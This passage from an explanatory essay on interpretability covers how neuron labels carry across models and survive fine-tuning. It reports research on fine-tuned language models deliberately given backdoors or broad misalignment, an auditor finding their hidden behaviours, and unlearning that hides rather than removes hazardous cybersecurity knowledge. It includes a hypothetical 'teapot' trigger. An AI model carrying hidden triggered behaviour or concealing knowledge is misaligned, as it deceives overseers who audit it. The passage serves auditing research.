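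Evidence from macaques and people also supports the argument from recurrence. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted activity in part of the macaque visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of people's choices and the other half 37%, where guessing would give 33%. This difference is reliable but small. Macaques and people have a very different history from models trained on ImageNet, though they also benefit from telling kinds of object apart.

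### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further for a new purpose. Each neuron keeps its place in the network, so researchers don't have to search for its match. In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned language model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, using models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from another model's outputs.

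Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining, the initial training on general text. Their other study had found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, which makes a neuron's function easier to describe. The neurons also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. If fine-tuning had given most neurons entirely new functions, labels from the original model would have been of little use to the auditor.

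A model's behaviour can therefore change a great deal while many of its labels stay the same. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The dimensions for these facts may keep their meaning after the model stops using them to answer, so its answers alone are not enough to judge whether that meaning has been lost.

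Reuse after fine-tuning is still a limited test of whether labels survive a new training task. The fine-tuned model usually has to keep writing ordinary language, and fine-tuning doesn't require it to rebuild most of what it learned in pretraining. Further training can change a network's dimensions. In the vision study, the dimensions became more universal in eight of the nine models given extra training to match people's similarity judgements.

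Fine-tuning may change what a neuron fires on without changing its output vector. Suppose a neuron makes words about anger more likely and normally fires on insults. Fine-tuning then creates a backdoor by making it fire on "teapot" as well. The label "anger" still describes the neuron's output, but "insults" no longer covers everything it fires on. If a neuron's content depends on what training rewarded, firing on "teapot" was a mistake before fine-tuning but not afterwards, so the content has changed with the training task. A researcher who looked only at the output vector would see no difference.
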